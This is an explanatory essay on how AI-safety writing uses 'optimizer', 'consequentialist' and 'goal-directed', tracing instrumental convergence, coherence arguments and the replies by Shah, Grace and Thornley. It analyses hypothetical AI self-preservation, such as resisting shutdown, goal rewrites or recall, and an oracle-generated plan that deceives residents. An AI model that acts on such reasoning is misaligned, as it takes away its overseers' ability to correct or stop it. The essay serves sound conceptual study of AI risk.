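# "Consequentialist" and "goal-directed" as words for systems that steer outcomes, and their part in arguments about AI risk

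## The words and the arguments they appear in

AI safety researchers use the words "optimizer", "consequentialist" and "goal-directed" for systems that steer events towards some outcomes rather than others. "Optimizer" was already used in mathematics and computer science, "consequentialist" in moral philosophy, and "goal-directed" in biology and control engineering. The choice of word matters because the premise of a well-known argument that advanced AI will seek power is that it will be a system of this kind.

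When someone argues that an advanced AI will seek power because it will be an optimizer, "optimizer" could mean that the AI will run procedures that solve optimization problems, or that it will reliably push the world in some direction. The researcher Joar Skalse gave these two senses separate labels in 2019. A timetabling program fits only the first sense, because it solves optimization problems but changes nothing beyond the timetable it prints. A thermostat holds a house at 19 degrees without solving any such problems, so it fits only the second. Neither seeks power, so an AI being an optimizer in either sense is not enough to show that it will seek power.

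### The basic terms

An objective function is a rule that scores every candidate solution. For a delivery firm's route planner, it might be the total distance driven, where lower is better. Search means generating candidates and comparing their scores. The planner searches by swapping two stops, keeping the change if the route gets shorter, and repeating.

Gradient descent searches over settings of adjustable numbers. Suppose the firm trains a neural network, which is a very large formula containing such numbers, to predict journey times. The training software works out whether a small increase in each number would raise or lower the prediction error, then moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, the update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers, $L$ for the error, $\nabla L$ for its slope and $\eta$ for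 the size of the step. Gradient descent is an optimization process, but the network it produces need not be one. This network may only turn an address and an hour into a number of minutes.

The environment is whatever the system acts on and observes, such as roads, traffic and pedestrians for a self-driving van. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "stop at a red light". The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) writes it as $\pi(u|x)$, the probability of taking action $u$ in state $x$. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with numerical rewards. The van acts, observes its new state and receives a score, and the training software adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

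Another textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), separates model-based methods, which use a model of the environment, from model-free methods, which look for a good policy by trial and error alone. A van with a model can avoid a road by working out that it leads into a traffic jam. An observer would see a model-free van avoid the same road, but it does so because turning there scored badly during training, without working out where the road goes.

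A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Suppose a parcel on time is worth 10, a late parcel 4 and a lost parcel 0. If the motorway gives an even chance of the parcel being on time or lost, its expected utility is 5. If the back roads guarantee a late parcel, their expected utility is 4, so an expected utility maximizer takes the motorway. If a late parcel were worth 6 instead, the maximizer would take the back roads. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that expected utility maximization is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. It constrains how an agent gets from its preferences to its choices, and he calls even that a substantive assumption.

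The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats choosing the policy with the highest expected total reward as an instance of maximizing expected utility. That describes the aim of training, but the trained policy may not compute expected utilities when it runs.

"Agent" also has more than one meaning. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* defines an agent as anything that can change state, act and receive feedback, and gives robots, cars and drones as examples. Tarsney uses the word more narrowly, for roughly a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. The model-free van fits the textbook's definition, but it is doubtful whether it fits Tarsney's.

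### Instrumental convergence

Arguments that go from calling a system an "optimizer" to saying it "seeks power" usually rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, certain means, such as staying switched on and having resources, would help to achieve a very wide range of final goals. An agent that picks its actions for their effect on its final goal therefore has a reason to pursue those means, almost whatever the goal is, and many intelligent agents are likely to do so.

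The usual example, which Tarsney takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to survive even if nobody gave it a wish to. Keeping its goals unaltered is another commonly proposed instrumental goal. If someone rewrites an AI that maximizes paperclips so that it minimizes them, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so the AI's current goal gives it a reason to prevent the rewrite. Bostrom paired the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both theses are right, great intelligence doesn't guarantee harmless aims, and power can be useful even for achieving aims that sound harmless.

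The disputed words do their work between the first sentence of the thesis and the last. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's statement into "goal realization", the claim that certain things would help achieve many goals, and "goal pursuit", the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to go after those things. Goal realization is a claim about goals and the world, and it could be true on a planet with no agents at all. To get from there to goal pursuit, many arguments assume that artificial agents have goals and optimize for them, often in something like the sense of expected utility maximization. "Optimizer", "consequentialist" and "goal-directed" are all names for a system of which that assumption is supposed to be true, and they are not equally demanding names. (Whether the whole argument for power-seeking succeeds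 is a further matter.)

### "Consequentialist" in ethics and in AI

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe coined "consequentialism" in 1958, in *Modern Moral Philosophy*. She was criticizing a doctrine she traced to the Victorian moralist Henry Sidgwick, that people are as responsible for effects they merely foresee as for effects they intend. She imagines a man supporting a child who must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, which would end his support. On Sidgwick's view, if he chose prison he would be as responsible for the loss of support as if he had abandoned the child on purpose. He must therefore weigh that loss against the disgraceful act, and may well conclude that he ought to commit the act. Anscombe thought this reasoning corrupt and meant the name as a reproach.

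Philosophers today use "consequentialism" mainly for a view about right action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, the word shifted to this meaning after Anscombe introduced it. *Modern Moral Philosophy Before and After Anscombe* (2020) disputes how much the meaning changed, since Anscombe also described her opponents as believing that the right action is the one with the best possible consequences. She did write that, but three pages before she introduced the word, which first appears in her passage on responsibility.

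Moral consequentialism, as the term is now used, is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences. The label is broad enough that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* applies it even to the absurd theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. Like other moral theories, though, this one is about what people ought to do.

In AI safety, a "consequentialist" is usually a system that chooses actions because it predicts they will bring about outcomes it prefers. The term describes how the system chooses, and applies whether the preferred outcomes are good, bad or pointless. A program that picks its actions by forecasting how many paperclips each would yield is a consequentialist in this sense, though it has no moral views. A person can also accept moral consequentialism, the view that acts are right because of their results,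 and hardly ever choose by forecasting, because they believe that keeping promises without calculation gets better results than calculating.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, sorts out the confusion this causes. *‘Consequentialism’ is being used to mean several different things* separates three uses:

- ethical consequentialism, the moral theory;
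- decision consequentialism, in which an agent weighs its possible actions and picks the one with the best expected utility, and which the post attributes to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky;
- "explicit consequence analysis", the habit of consulting estimates of probability and value when choosing, say, a charity or a career.

According to the post, people who confuse the different uses of "consequentialist" come to think that morality requires them to calculate all the time, and some of them may burn out. For AI, the corresponding mistake would be to take "the system is a consequentialist" as a description of its ethics, and to find it reassuring or alarming depending on one's opinion of utilitarians.

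One commenter under the post added a fourth use, from the theory of choices made over time, where a decision rule is consequentialist if it looks only at future choices and payoffs and ignores past ones. In the example, an agent considering an addictive drug at first ranks "take it once and stop" first, "never take it" second and "carry on taking it" last, but after one dose it will prefer to carry on. A "resolute" chooser takes the drug once and then stops because that was the plan, while a chooser who looks only forward ignores the plan and carries on. The commenter wasn't sure how this related to Yudkowsky's sense. Tarsney's formal account connects the two, because his expected utility maximizer ranks its current options without regard to its past choices and so is also a consequentialist in the commenter's sense. This condition is stricter than "cares about outcomes", and people who keep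 resolutions don't always meet it.

### "Goal-directed" before AI safety

The modern discussion of goal-directed machines goes back to the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, that work led to a short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called an object's behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. They conceded that this was vague, but their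 examples sharpen it somewhat. A torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose. A roulette wheel does not, and neither does a clock, because although people build clocks for a purpose, a clock's movement does not tend towards any final condition.

The torpedo works by negative feedback. Signals from the target show how far off course it is, and the size of the error determines the correction. The three men also divided feedback-controlled behaviour into predictive and non-predictive kinds, a distinction later writers on AI would make again. An amoeba follows a source without extrapolating where the source is going, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Both count as purposeful, so "goal-directed" was from early on a wider word than "consequentialist" in the forecasting sense.

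Philosophers of biology then looked for tests, and two have lasted. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, explain them with the torpedo. It shows persistence if it returns to a path towards the ship after the noise of passing whales draws it off course, and plasticity if it finds the ship whether the crew launches it from the south or from the west. Lee and McShea measure persistence by how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity by how much longer its path is than that of a perfectly direct traveller starting from the same distance. They applied the measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a gradient of heat, and found that the two properties come in degrees and are partly independent. Someone must settle what the goal is before the measures can be used. Lee and McShea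 state explicitly that no score marks the point at which a system becomes goal-directed.

They were cautious because a definition of "goal-directed" can include too much or too little. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom when pushed aside and reaches it from any point on the rim, but few people want to call it goal-directed. The philosopher Ernest Nagel added a condition to exclude it. A definition that requires feedback from the goal has the opposite problem, because it excludes searches for things that don't exist. Knights searched persistently for the Holy Grail, though no signal from it can have corrected their course.

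Behaviour can also leave the goal unclear. The philosopher of biology Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Their response to artificial lamps shows that they keep the light around them roughly constant. But natural selection probably favoured this habit for a benefit that is correlated with light in a pond, such as avoiding predators, and the plankton follow the light even when a lamp breaks that correlation.

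Researchers who study animal minds use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for behaviour that comes from an inner representation of the goal. Nagel counts an insect flying towards a lamp as goal-directed, but for these researchers it is a standard example of behaviour that isn't. In one of their tests, a rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing was a habit rather than goal-directed.

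### Behavioural and mechanistic definitions

Much of this disagreement is over whether to define the words behaviourally, only by what a system does, or mechanistically, by how it works inside. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) finds the same division in current AI research and illustrates it with a mouse in a maze. A researcher taking the behavioural approach watches whether the mouse's turns lead to the cheese, while one taking the mechanistic approach looks inside the mouse for a state that corresponds to the goal. The wiki page *Goal-Directedness* on LessWrong, a forum where much AI-safety discussion takes place, includes both agents that represent a desired end state and plan a way to it, and agents with only "implicit" goal-directedness, a learned policy that happens to bring the environment to a certain state.

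The distinction between behavioural and mechanistic accounts is not always clear. Rosenblueth and colleagues called their method "behavioristic" and expressly set aside the object's internal structure. Lee and McShea nevertheless place them at the start of the mechanistic tradition, because requiring negative feedback restricts how the behaviour can come about. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a feedback loop runs partly through the world, where an observer can see it, and partly through the machine.

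People can apply behavioural definitions without examining a system's internals, which is a big advantage when those internals are a network of billions of numbers. But these definitions can mistake a simple rule for planning. Okasha gives the example of the hunting spider *Portia*, taken from the animal-behaviour literature. The spider scans the terrain and then makes a long detour to its prey, losing sight of it on the way, as if it were carrying out a plan. Experiments found that it instead follows a rule of thumb, choosing its direction from moment to moment according to whether it sees horizontal lines. A planner would make the same detour on ordinary ground, but should take a different route where the lines are misleading.

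Mechanistic definitions can tell those two apart, but they have other problems. Different mechanisms can produce the same pursuit of cheese, so a researcher who has found the mechanism in one mouse may not recognise the one in the next. The goal is also not always wholly inside the animal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement reflects how well the system fits the observer's model of it. Okasha, by contrast, thinks goal-directedness could be an objective feature of the world, but only if goal-directed processes share something internal, most plausibly a representation of the goal that helps to produce the behaviour.

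In the argument about power, how much an observer can infer from good performance depends on the definition used. A homing torpedo passes the behavioural tests of persistence and plasticity. But it would not block a recall signal unless its builders had designed or trained it to, because it does not predict that being recalled would make it miss the ship. A system that makes such predictions and chooses its actions based on them could block the signal the first time the situation arose.

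## 2008 to 2018: how the three words entered AI safety

"Optimizer" came into arguments about AI risk partly as a way to avoid the word "intelligence". People can argue about whether a machine is really intelligent, but the answer makes no difference if the machine breaks into computer networks and kills everyone. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, therefore wrote about "optimization processes", meaning processes that steer events into outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. He preferred this phrase to "optimizer" because he also wanted to cover natural selection, which has no mind, and the economy and history of science that produced the nuclear power plant. He thought people needed only the notion of a powerful optimization process to discuss an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale.

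### Optimization power in bits

To measure how powerful such a process is, Yudkowsky compared its result with what a random choice would produce. Count the possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process reached, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The smaller this share, the smaller the target the process hit. Minus the base-2 logarithm of the share is the optimization power in bits:

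$$\text{power}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

If the process reaches the single best of 1,024 outcomes, the share of outcomes at least that good is 1/1,024, or $2^{-10}$, and the power is 10 bits. If it reaches only the 32nd best, the share is 1/32 and the power is 5 bits. Twenty bits corresponds to a share of about one in a million. If some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, the share is the total probability of the outcomes at least as good as the one reached.

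The measure applies equally well to both later senses of "optimizer". Suppose a school has 1,024 possible timetables, only one of them free of clashes. A program that finds that timetable exerts 10 bits. Suppose also that a building has ten rooms, each with an independent, even chance of being too cold if unheated. Thermostats that keep all ten rooms warm reach one of $2^{10}$ equally likely outcomes, so they exert 10 bits too. The number is the same even though the program's outcomes are entries in a list of solutions and the thermostats' outcomes are states of the world.

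Yudkowsky's examples include both changes to the world and solutions to abstract problems. He wrote about the tiny fraction of arrangements of atoms that make a working Toyota Corolla, winning moves among legal chess moves, and minds that steer the future. This range weakens his view that the notion of a powerful optimization process is all the discussion needs. A program that finds the only consistent setting of 1,000 yes-or-no variables exerts 1,000 bits of optimization and may change nothing except what is on a screen. For the notion to be enough, the outcomes must be states of the world, and the formula doesn't include that condition.

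The formula also leaves out the time and resources a system uses. One commenter pointed out that if these don't count, the "best" algorithm is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as *efficient* optimization, and proposed measuring it by dividing optimization power by the resources used. By that definition evolution is powerful but stupid, because it takes far more time and material than a human engineer. In 2012, a contributor to *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong discussion, still called the terminology misleading.

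A harder problem is where the order of preference comes from. The economist Robin Hanson commented under *Optimization* that we could explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences unless we limit which preferences a thing might have. Yudkowsky replied that talk of preferences is justified only when it helps to predict what will happen. Someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can predict its victory far more easily than its moves, whereas predicting where billiard balls will end up usually requires following their paths.

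Yudkowsky put the same test in terms of message length. Describing what a system wants, and how good it is at getting it, should make the whole description of events shorter. *Measuring Optimization Power*, his longer post of October 2008, gives the example of a coin that always comes up heads. Adding that the coin wants to come up heads is unnecessary, because "it always comes up heads" already predicts every flip. He admitted that this makes optimization depend partly on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind might not need the idea that humans have goals, because it could predict our brains as we predict a machine with moving parts.

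### From evolution to Arbital's "consequentialist"

A year earlier, Yudkowsky had begun to use "consequentialist" for a way of reaching outcomes, in posts about evolution. A summary of one of them, *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (November 2007), reposted on LessWrong by MinibearRex (2011), contrasts DNA, which learns from actual consequences, with brains, which can imagine consequences. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky wrote that evolution could in principle have produced a "pure reproductive consequentialist", a creature that wants only to reproduce and works out everything else. Evolution produced reward signals instead. Most animals can't foresee that a child who eats fatty food now will survive the winter, so their brains make fatty food rewarding.

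"Goal-directed" came into use less formally. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) called the leading chess programs goal-directed to show that a machine need not be conscious to pursue its preferences. They also adopted a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and called it the "optimization power" concept. By then all three words could refer to much the same thing, and writers switched between them with little comment.

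The fullest early account of "consequentialist" is on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material in the mid-2010s. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines consequentialist reasoning as selecting policies on the basis of their predicted consequences. Its main example is the familiar inference that a paperclip maximizer would make itself more intelligent if it could. Anyone who draws that inference assumes that:

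- the machine can forecast what will happen if it improves itself and if it doesn't;
- it forecasts more paperclips in the end if it improves itself, and fewer if it doesn't;
- it ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain;
- it takes the action that it predicts will lead to more paperclips.

Each assumption can fail while the others hold. The first fails if the machine models the steel market well but has no model of itself. The second fails if the upgrade would stop production for longer than it could ever make up, in which case the machine won't upgrade even though it is a consequentialist. A machine might also forecast well and rank outcomes by paperclips but choose its actions some other way, like a firm whose managers never read the planning department's forecasts. Arbital adds that a coherent agent needs a utility function, not just a ranking, because forecasts are usually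 uncertain.

A chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist in this sense, but only within chess. It won't interfere with its power supply to win a game, because power supplies don't appear in its forecasts. Humans can follow a chain of events from one domain into another, which Arbital calls cross-domain consequentialism. For example, someone might choose a chess move to win a game and with it a tournament, then use the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. An AI that could learn many domains and reason across them would begin to be a consequentialist about the real world.

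Arbital uses "pseudoconsequentialist" for systems, such as natural selection, that behave in some ways as if they chose actions for the sake of particular futures, but without an explicit model or forecasts. It is nearly right to say that spiders build webs in order to catch prey, although the process that gave them this behaviour had no representation of prey. It only kept the DNA of spiders that had reproduced. The difference from a consequentialist shows when the environment changes. When humans invented birth control, natural selection didn't immediately respond, because our DNA was selected in an environment without it. The 2007 title had applied "consequentialism" to DNA without the prefix, so the meaning of "consequentialist" had since narrowed.

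A program trained by reinforcement learning to play the video game Pong may be another pseudoconsequentialist. It may just repeat moves that won before, without predicting their results, and this will keep working as long as the game stays the same. Suppose a programmer swaps the controls, so that "up" moves the paddle down. A program that predicts the results of its moves can recover as soon as it corrects one fact in its model. A program that only repeats past moves has no such fact to correct, and will keep making them until more training changes its behavior. Both would lose points at first, since predictions can also be out of date, so an observer would learn more from how each recovered than from its first mistake.

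According to Arbital, reasoning about instrumental convergence generally needs at least pseudoconsequentialism. It is plausible that pseudoconsequentialism is enough for means that past selection has already tested. Animals run from predators because those that ran left more offspring, and they didn't have to forecast anything. This is less plausible for new means. A Pong player that never encountered an off switch in training had no chance to learn to protect one. If it did protect the switch, that would be evidence of something closer to forecasting, or of training on situations similar enough for the habit to carry over.

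Arbital also claims that the only thing people can say about how a chess program far beyond human level plays is that it makes the moves that will win. They may say that a weak program likes to control the centre, but the stronger program will give up the centre whenever that wins. One reader wasn't sure, and imagined two superhuman programs that an expert could tell apart by their moves, one as daring as Mikhail Tal and the other as defensive as Tigran Petrosian, both former world champions. The two ideas are compatible, since many positions have several winning moves and a program can choose among them by style and still win. Arbital's claim would be wrong only if the daring program attacked even when this threw away the win.

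### Can consequentialism be taken out?

If an AI is dangerous because it forecasts outcomes and chooses actions by those forecasts, one response is to build AI that doesn't. Arbital gives several reasons to expect this to be difficult. Most of an advanced AI's usefulness comes from planning, so an AI that doesn't plan may not be useful. Hard optimization of almost anything may also produce consequentialists, as natural selection eventually produced humans. And an AI might have to be consequentialist in its internal workings, for instance in choosing what to think about next, to be clever enough to help. Arbital doesn't call the project hopeless, but it warns against assuming that engineers can build the same AI without the consequentialist parts.

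The argument from evolution is suggestive, but it rests on a single case. Selection has also produced millions of species that don't plan as humans do, and many of them thrive. The human case does show that a process that makes no forecasts can produce a system that makes them, so a training method that doesn't plan could still produce a system that does.

One of two proposals Arbital considers for avoiding consequentialism is the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Arbital objects that many proposals for using an oracle involve asking it for plans, which humans then carry out. (Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a related passage about software tools that search for solutions.) How much the objection proves depends on the question. Answering "Is this proof valid?" doesn't require a plan, but to answer "How can we get this bridge built by June?" well, the oracle must forecast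 what different plans would lead to and rank them by the result. The best-ranked plan could include misleading the residents who might object, and the builders might follow it without noticing the deception.

So the plan can be dangerous for the reasons Arbital gives, but that doesn't mean the oracle is dangerous too. The oracle selects the plan based on what would happen if people carried it out, but it need not select its *answer* based on what will happen once people read it. A delivery firm's route planner compares routes by their predicted length, without taking into account whether an answer might persuade the firm to buy it a faster computer. In the terms of the paperclip example, such an oracle makes and ranks forecasts but doesn't act on a ranking of its own possible effects. It would have no reason to resist being switched off halfway through planning the bridge. Whether training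 would reliably produce such an oracle is an empirical question.

The other proposal is an AI that imitates a person, doing what the person would do whatever the consequences. Arbital replies that an AI imitating a human who plans "must be representing consequentialism inside itself somewhere". This is false for a small set of situations, because a table of the moves a grandmaster played in a thousand positions reproduces those moves without planning. But a chess position has about thirty legal moves, so four moves by each player give around 650 billion possible continuations, and no one could fill in a table for whole games. An imitator that matched the grandmaster in positions nobody had seen before would have to do something that achieved the same as planning.

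Even then, a faithful imitator plans towards the person's goals, and it also copies the person's willingness to stop for the night. Arbital's argument shows that imitation doesn't get rid of consequentialism, but not that the imitator has aims of its own. Whether it has its own aims matters more for predicting whether it would seek power.

### Coherence arguments and the twitching robot

Arbital's warning is about AI that people would find useful. Another argument was supposed to apply to any sufficiently intelligent system, whatever its makers wanted. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink they prefer. Starting with tea, they pay to swap it for juice, then the juice for coffee, then the coffee for tea. They now have the drink they started with and three pennies less. Economists call this a money pump. The person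 has followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect they care about and better in none.

Coherence arguments generalize from such cases to the claim that any agent which can't be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. A very intelligent AI would notice and avoid such strategies, so it should look to us like an expected utility maximizer. Many people think expected utility maximizers are dangerous, so it seems to follow that any very intelligent AI is dangerous.

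The AI researcher Rohin Shah rejected the last step. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, showed that every possible system maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Take any system, and let a history be a complete record of what it observes and does. Define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is what the system would do at that point} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

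The system always produces a history with utility 1, however the world responds. No history has higher utility, so the system maximizes expected utility. Shah's version gives a point for each matching action instead of one for the whole history. Scoring the whole history avoids a small complication. With a point per action, a system could sometimes score higher by making one wrong move that kept it running longer.

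The same construction works for a robot that only twitches. It has no sensors, and its motors follow a fixed list of ten twitches, each to the left or to the right. There are 1,024 possible lists, and $U$ gives 1 to the robot's list and 0 to the other 1,023. By this standard the robot is a perfect expected utility maximizer. Nobody can pump money out of it, since it never trades. If someone unplugs it after the fourth twitch, it has still done what it would do at each point, so the history is still worth 1 and the robot has no reason to prevent the unplugging. A machine whose utility rose with the number of twitches would have such a reason, but the robot's behaviour gives no grounds for ascribing that utility function to it.

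The robot also exerts 10 bits of optimization power if $U$ supplies the order of preference, as much as the timetabling program and the thermostats. This is the problem Hanson had raised ten years earlier. Yudkowsky's test of message length deals with it neatly, because a description of what the robot "wants" has to list the ten twitches, and the list takes 10 bits. The talk of preferences saves nothing. (Researchers have since designed measures of goal-directedness that give such utility functions no credit.)

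The construction implies that everything maximizes some expected utility, so this property can't explain why some systems are dangerous and others aren't. Shah's point holds even for a very intelligent system. He imagines one that can predict the world accurately and knows how to bring about different outcomes, but whose predictions have no influence on its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a claim about what people do, and the coherence argument was not supposed to depend on claims of that kind.

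He applies the same reasoning to the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. If the function scores whole histories, a slight mistake might be giving 1 instead of 0 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The catastrophic mistakes people have in mind are in functions about large matters, such as whether people's experiences reflect reality, and maximizing one of those is already goal-directed behaviour. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, a founding text of the argument about power, doesn't derive goals from intelligence but begins by defining an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world.

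The construction works only if the utility function can score histories that include the system's own actions. If it could score only states of the world at a moment, and the twitches left no trace, no function could single out the robot's list. Shah accepts this, but sees no reason to assume that an AI's preferences would be only about such states. He also accepts that an AI with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple to write down. Neither concession restores the original argument, since each adds an assumption about how the AI works. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, one of the first long replies, called Shah's reasoning technically sound but said it missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

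### The same construction in ethics

Moral philosophers had been arguing about a similar construction for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes how to turn a moral theory that isn't about outcomes into one that is. The method ranks the outcomes of acts the theory permits above the outcomes of acts it forbids, so that "do whatever has the highest-ranked outcome" gives the same verdicts as the original theory. For a theory on which people must obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it, the ranking puts outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above those in which the agent breaks one. This works because the "outcome" of an act includes the act itself, just as Shah's histories include the robot's twitches.

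Most people think that Abe shouldn't break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But ranking outcomes by the number of broken promises implies that he should, since one is fewer than two. Philosophers who want to keep the common view let the ranking differ from person to person, so that Abe's ranking puts his own promises first.

James Dreier has argued that two theories that agree on every verdict are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. This would make the distinction between consequentialist and other moral theories empty. The usual answer is that the theories still differ on *why* an act is wrong. For example, lying could be wrong because God forbids it or because of where its outcome ranks. The method is also not limited to outcomes, since it can turn utilitarianism into a version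 of Kant's ethics by stipulating that an act respects humanity exactly when it produces the most happiness.

For AI, it matters in practice why a system acts as it does. Two moral theories that agree in every possible case will never recommend different acts, but an engineer sees a machine in only some cases. An engineer can write a utility function that fits what a van has done so far and still not know whether the van forecasts traffic jams or avoids a road out of habit. The engineer therefore can't use the function to predict whether the van will change its route once the council widens the road.

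The construction works better for machines than for moral theories in one respect. A moral theory may hold that every available act is wrong in some tragic situations. Campbell Brown points out that no ranking can reproduce this, because at least one outcome will have nothing ranked above it. A transitive ranking also cannot reproduce a theory on which A is morally better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A robot always does something, even if it only stands still, so there is always a history to which $U$ can give 1.

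### A pressure towards goals

In the best-known reply to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts the logic but disputes its relevance. She points out that coherence could make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible. A twitching robot could be coherent, but coherent systems might still rarely twitch. She also argues that coherence depends on what is going on inside a system. For example, two parked cars might each hold a couple, one enjoying a chat and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and their car will probably drive off when they do.

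Suppose a bot arranges a gym membership for its owner at $5 a week. It pays $2 more to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at the start, and can't go to the morning classes. Someone could invent a utility function that makes these choices ideal, such as one that values agreeing to offers. But if the bot wants a good membership and wants to save money, and weighs the two differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change, if it can notice the waste.

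Grace describes other ways the pressure could act. Designers have reason to fix wasteful systems, training procedures that aim at success favour less wasteful ones, and coherent systems may outcompete the rest. She expects a system that becomes more coherent to end up close to where it started, and hardly any such process to end in a wish to perform one particular series of twitches. A system that has been trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin. It will then pursue red and blue balls with less waste, and so be more goal-directed than before.

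This makes it plausible that systems which already have something like preferences will pursue them more consistently over time, but it gives much less reason to think that a system without preferences will acquire them. Grace writes that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature with only a tendency to behave in certain ways, although the people who built it may put similar pressure on it. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices about gambles after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure can't be overwhelming, but engineers can change a program far faster than evolution changes a species.

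The effect of coherence also depends on what an AI's preferences are about. An AI that cares about following instructions, but follows them inconsistently, might become more consistent about following them. Coherence would then make it more reliable without turning it towards any particular state of the world. Grace's argument relies heavily on her guess that people will build AI systems that start out caring about things like "money and points and clicks". She and Shah disagree less about what people will build than their titles suggest, because he too thinks that people have reasons to build goal-directed AI. He objected to the claim that the mathematics shows AI will be goal-directed.

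### Are there any coherence theorems?

Shah had not questioned the theorems themselves, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley did. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he went through the results that AI-safety writers usually cite and found none stating that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences can be represented in this way if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but it does not involve dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy two of the axioms, completeness and transitivity.

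Thornley attacks the completeness axiom, which requires that, of any two options, an agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose something can still violate this axiom. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, and Thornley says that such a person has a preferential gap. An agent with preferential gaps doesn't satisfy completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences.

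Such agents seem vulnerable to a money pump. Someone has the egg and a dollar. They have no preference between these and the album, so they may accept the album in exchange. They also have no preference between the album and the egg alone, so they may then swap the album for the egg, having lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley answers that their preferences don't force them to make the second swap. They can adopt a policy of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, they won't accept the egg alone, so they keep the album. The policy never requires an agent to act against a preference if the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences.

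The policy takes account of the past, and the dispute is partly about whether a rational agent may do that. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book offers money pumps for all four axioms, assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Economists call a decision rule consequentialist if it meets this condition. Thornley's agent isn't consequentialist in that sense, but it may still choose its actions by forecasting their outcomes, which is all that Arbital's definition requires. It also still prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it, so it can have instrumental reasons to get money, and failing to maximize expected utility doesn't make it harmless.

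Shah finds a utility function for every system and Thornley describes agents that have none, but both can be right because they mean different kinds of function. Shah's function scores complete histories, so it fits whatever the agent does with the egg and the album, even if the agent is inconsistent. Thornley's function would have to score the egg and the album themselves and agree with the agent's preferences between them. An argument that uses Shah's kind of function reaches a true but uninformative conclusion, while one that uses Thornley's kind needs completeness as a further premise.

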